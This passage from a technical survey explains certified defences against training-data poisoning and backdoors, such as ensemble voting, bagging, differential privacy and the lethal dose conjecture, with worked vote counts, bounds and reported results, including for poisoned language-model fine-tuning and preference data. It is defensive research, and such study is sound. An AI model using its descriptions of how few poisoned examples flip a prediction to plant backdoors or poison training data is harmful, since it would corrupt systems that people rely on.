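A certificate can't exceed k/2, so a large one needs many parts, which leaves each model few examples to learn from. On MNIST with 20 digits per part, a single model is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the vote is right 70% of the time, compared with about 92% for the ordinary networks in the gradient-matching experiments. The attacks in those experiments altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, while a certificate of nine changes covers only four altered images.

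Splitting doesn't add much training time, since each model sees little data, but every prediction requires running k models.

The last row is for an attacker who can flip labels but not change the images. The developer can then learn features from all the images without using the labels, and split only the labels. Levine and Feizi assign images to parts by their position in a sorted list, so a flipped label stays in its part and counts as one change.

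### Overlapping parts and random samples

Assuming that every poisoned part lowers the lead by two votes is often too pessimistic, because poisoning a model that already votes "dog" doesn't lower the lead of "cat" over "dog". *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses this to get a tighter bound. It splits the data into kd small parts and trains kd models, each on d of the parts. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models, but the developer can now check how the d models that share a part vote. If a share a of them vote "cat" and a share b vote "dog", an attacker who controls all d can lower the lead by at most (1 + a − b)/k of all the votes, instead of 2/k.

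In the example, a − b averages 0.36 over the parts. If every part were average, the lead would hold after 66 changes. An attacker would choose the parts whose models most favour "cat", so the certificate lies between 45 and 66, assuming the models vote in the same proportions as before. In tests, the share of images with a correct, certified answer rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, with no loss of clean accuracy, but the developer has to train d times as many models.

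*Bagging* trains each model on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. Suppose each model gets 200 random draws from 50,000 examples, of which the attacker has altered m. A sample contains an altered example with probability

t = 1 − (1 − m/50,000)²⁰⁰,

so no label's share of the vote can change by more than t, and the lead falls by at most 2t. If 64% of models vote "cat" and 28% vote "dog", as before, the lead survives 49 alterations, compared with 22 for fixed parts.

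These percentages are averages over all possible samples. The developer has to estimate them by training many models, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues note that this risk accumulates as the model makes more predictions. They also compare published results on CIFAR-10. With ten poisoned examples, the method with fixed parts certified a correct answer for more than 46% of test images, while bagging, with a 0.1% error rate, did so for less than 40%. With 20 poisoned examples, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%.

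### Random labels and differential privacy

A developer can also randomise the labels. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier method by Elan Rosenfeld and co-workers that in effect flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a model, and takes the most common answer over all possible flips. A few malicious flips are then hard to distinguish from the random ones.

With two classes and a 40% chance of flipping each label, guaranteeing a prediction against 175 malicious flips requires the model to give the same answer on all but about 3 in 100 million random relabellings. That rate is too low to confirm by sampling, so for linear models the method uses a mathematical bound on the probability instead. It certified a median of 175 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 392 for Levine and Feizi's voting method.

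*Differential privacy* requires the training algorithm itself to be random. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes E,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Applying this m times gives the *group privacy* formula for training sets that differ in m examples:

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

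If δ is zero, m changes can multiply the probability that the trained model gets x wrong by at most e^(mε). With ε = 0.1, for instance, 20 changes can raise a 1% chance of error to at most 7.4%.

The formula also gives a certificate for the most likely answer. If the model answers "cat" with probability p₁ and "dog" with probability p₂, "cat" stays ahead as long as

m < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε).

With 64% and 28%, and ε = 1, this guarantee doesn't cover even one change. To cover 45 changes, ε would have to be below about 0.009, which is far stricter than usual for neural networks. Knowing the target input gives an attacker no extra advantage, because the definition already covers every set of outcomes.

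### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes the limit on certificates mentioned earlier, that if x takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones in a training set of size N. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its models learn from as few examples as possible. Developers would then have to look for better learners instead of better ways to vote.

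The argument compares two data distributions with different correct answers at x. If their total variation distance is t, a learner needs n clean examples to tell them apart, where n is on the order of 1/t. As in the earlier attack on linear regression, an attacker can hide the difference, here by changing about tN of the N training examples, which is about N/n.

The paper proves the conjecture in three cases:

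- Each of k inputs has its own class, and the learner must find out which is which. It needs on the order of k examples, and the attacker needs about N/k changes.
- There are M equally common inputs with unrelated labels. The learner needs about M examples and the attacker about N/M changes, roughly the number of times x appears.
- The classes are normal distributions with equal spread. Both numbers then also depend on how much closer x lies to the centre of its own class than to the next one.

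The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data, which no attacker can influence.

The experiments test whether better learners give better certificates. With stronger data augmentation, which adds varied copies of each image, individual models reached the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and with a quarter to a third of it on traffic signs. Using these models in the vote roughly doubled the certified number of changes on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

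That fits the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out a better defence of a different kind. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had larger certificates than the vote when low accuracy was acceptable, which seemed to be a counterexample. But the vote gave similar results when it used a nearest-neighbour rule with the same image features.

### Exact certificates for label flips

Voting certificates assume that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote, which can be far too pessimistic for a strongly regularised model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many flipped labels it takes to make each model give each wrong answer. They then find which models an attacker could target to change the overall vote with the fewest flipped labels. This is a form of the knapsack problem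 that a computer can solve quickly.

For the first step, they use the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and strong enough regularisation, its answer at x is the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ Q(x, xᵢ),

where the kernel Q comes from the network's design. Flipping label i changes the sum by 2yᵢQ(x, xᵢ), so the attacker's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most to the correct answer. Counting how many flips change the sign gives the exact number.

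With ten parts, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips (0.44% of the 50,000 labels), while the ordinary voting rule can certify at most five. With 1,000 parts, the median fell to 173 (0.35%). On MNIST, it fell from 356 flips (0.59%) with 12 parts to 82 (0.14%) with 1,200. For a single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data, some correct predictions survived up to 1,000 flips (2%). Splitting the data finely can therefore lose robustness that the models already have.

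These comparisons depend on strong regularisation, and with very weak regularisation, using more parts helped. Levine and Feizi's result of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, from a different kind of model, is still higher than 219. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the error shrinks as a real network gets wider.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have an ensemble vote on each token before moving to the next. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate among its tokens.

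Forcing a particular answer can be harder than just changing the answer. In the example with 160, 70 and 20 votes, 46 changes are always enough to make the runner-up win. Making a token with no votes win takes 81, because 80 changes only bring it level with the leader at 80 votes each. A developer worried about one specific harmful output that has no votes can therefore rely on the larger number.

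Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools, each on a separate part of a 50,000-example dataset. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran all the models in turn. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced the median to 163 examples (0.33%) and the accuracy to 54%.

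Ensembles can also resist attacks much larger than those their certificates cover. In one experiment, researchers poisoned 10% of a set of human preference judgements to make models promote chosen names. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. No certificate covers that much poison, because a vote of 20 models can certify a prediction against fewer than ten changes to the training data.

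### Small triggers and graphs

A voting certificate still doesn't protect against a trigger that fools models trained on clean data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) addresses this by assuming a maximum size for the trigger and for the change to each poisoned example. The method trains each model on a random sample with noise added, and adds the same kind of noise to the test input. The noise masks small changes, so the models receive nearly the same distribution of data with or without the attack.

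An *f-divergence* measures how different two distributions are. Total variation distance is one example. Suppose each model trains on a random sample of the data, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and no change is longer than a. If a sample contains s altered examples, the distance is at most

2Φ( a√(s + 1) / (2σ) ) − 1,

where the extra 1 stands for the trigger on the test input. Averaging over s gives a limit on how far any label's share of the vote can move.

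If 2% of the examples are altered, each sample has 50 examples and σ = 2a, the average is about 0.27, so a lead of 54 percentage points is safe. Since 64% of the samples contain an altered example, without noise the same argument could not be used to certify any prediction, even against an attacker with no trigger. Rose and Oprea also use other divergences that give tighter bounds.

On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the method certified correct answers for more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training data (about 260 of 13,007 images) altered. An earlier method that added noise without sampling certified almost no test images when more than 0.5% of the training data was altered.

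The assumed changes were small, however, with a length of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, and turning a black patch of three by three pixels white is a change of length 3. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, the method had lost most of its advantage over plain bagging at length 2. It also needed 10,000 models for MNIST.

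Voting works poorly when labels are scarce, as they often are in graph data. In Cora-ML, a citation network of scientific papers, the task is to predict each paper's topic. According to Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, splitting its labels into 80 parts leaves each part with about ten labels to cover seven topics. The vote is then about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single neural network trained on all the data.

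To recover the lost accuracy, the training procedure for each part spreads that part's labels along the citation links, then adds the resulting model's most confident predictions as further labels. A false label still affects only one part, and accuracy typically recovers to between 70% and 80%. With 80 parts, a prediction can be certified against at most 40 flipped labels, or 5% of the roughly 800 labels. That share is large mainly because the training set is small.

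Gosch and colleagues also certify against false links. But a model that ignores links is immune to such attacks, so these certificates are useful only where certified accuracy exceeds that model's accuracy.

### Stable answers and correct answers

A spam filter that calls every message legitimate can't be poisoned, so all its answers, even the wrong ones, are certified against any amount of poisoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) therefore define a stronger guarantee in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. Their learner gives an answer with a level η, and the answer must be correct if the attacker corrupted at most a share η of the data and a known class of classifiers contains the correct rule.

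1. The correct rule makes no mistakes on clean data, so it disagrees with at most a share η of the corrupted training labels.
2. Consider every classifier in the class whose training error is at most η. The correct rule must be one of them.
3. If they all give x the same label, that label is correct. If not, the learner can't guarantee an answer at this level.

To find the highest safe level for x, the developer adds many copies of x with the opposite label and retrains, which finds the best classifier that gives x that label. If this classifier misclassifies a share e of the original training set, the prediction for x is guaranteed for every η below e. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this guarantee can be confident about more inputs. An attacker can still make the learner less confident, but can't make it confidently wrong without exceeding the stated level. If no classifier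 in the class is perfect, the learner can be wrong, but only on inputs that every low-error classifier in the class also gets wrong.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study essentially the same number, the fewest training errors a linear classifier can make while giving x the wrong label. They prove that computing it exactly is NP-complete, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist, and they bound it from both sides. Training with many copies of x gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, they split the data into small parts and add up the minimum number of errors in each.

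In census data, the upper bound averaged 2,542 of 80,136 labels (3.2%), while the lower bound averaged 87 (0.1%) and was zero for more than half of the test points. For one handwritten 0, changing two of about 1,400 labels was enough for some linear classifier to predict a 4.

These numbers are not certificates for a real model. When the researchers flipped the labels behind the upper bound in the census data, retrained classifiers gave the wanted answer only 33% of the time. A learner that tolerates training errors can also change its answer after far fewer flips. On one film-review dataset, the upper bound averaged 1,758 of 6,920 labels. An earlier relabelling method, which uses knowledge of how the victim trains, needed only 67 on average, and retraining gave the wanted answer 61% of the time. Balcan and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to data like these if no linear rule classifies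 them perfectly.

### Do rare groups get the smallest certificates?

If nothing else in the data reveals a rare group's label, theory suggests that predictions for that group can withstand only a little poison. When the labels of different inputs are unrelated, the Lethal Dose Conjecture implies that the number of poisoned examples a prediction can tolerate is roughly the number of times its input appears in the training data.

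The same effect appears when models vote. Suppose a developer splits 50,000 examples into 250 parts and trains one model on each, and one group has 50 examples. Only about 45 of the models are trained on any member of the group. If those models vote correctly and the other 205 guess at random among ten labels, the correct label gets about 65 votes. It leads the runner-up by roughly 40, which gives a certificate of about 20. By comparison, an image of a common kind that 230 models classify correctly has a certificate of at least 104.

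But the 205 models may not guess evenly. If they all mistake the group for a more common one, the wrong label wins by 160 votes and has a certificate of about 80. Every prediction for the group is then wrong despite its large certificate, so a developer should count only certificates for correct predictions.

The experiments above mostly report medians over whole test sets, so they don't test this directly. One comparison shows that factors other than frequency matter. The traffic sign data have fewer than 1,000 training images per class on average, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. With each training set split into 50 parts, the median certificate was 20 changes for traffic signs and 9 for CIFAR-10, probably because signs are easier to learn from a few examples. A rare group that is easy to recognise may therefore be safer than a common one that is hard to recognise.

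### One budget for many inputs

A certificate for one input holds even if the attacker uses the whole budget against that input. Certified accuracy therefore allows a different poisoned dataset for each test input, just as the targeted error defined earlier does. A *collective certificate* instead bounds how many of the inputs a single poisoned dataset can change.

Suppose five models vote on three inputs with two possible labels. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about the first input, models 1, 4 and 5 about the second, and models 2, 4 and 5 about the third. The correct label wins each vote by one, so one poisoned example could change any one of the three answers, and none has its own certificate. But no single model is right about all three inputs, so one poisoned example can change at most two answers. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one answer will not change.

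For larger sets, an optimisation program searches for the parts whose capture changes the most answers. Ghitu and Wicker did this for batches of 100 prompts, with 20 models trained on preference data. With five changes allowed, the share of prompts whose first token provably stayed the same rose from 45.2% to 54.4% for one model. With nine, the share rose by almost nothing for the three models they tested.

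They report much larger gains for preventing a specific harmful token, such as from 26% to 95.5% with nine changes. These gains are harder to trust because the program, as printed, lets the attacker change only the votes of models that already choose the harmful token, which is the reverse of the condition it needs. If the experiments used that version, the gains are overstated.

Collective certificates help most when different inputs depend on different models. Networks often represent members of one subpopulation similarly, so the same models tend to classify them all correctly, and a poisoned dataset that changes one prediction may change the rest. The certificate also covers only the inputs in the batch, while a subpopulation attack is meant to work on members who aren't in the batch yet.
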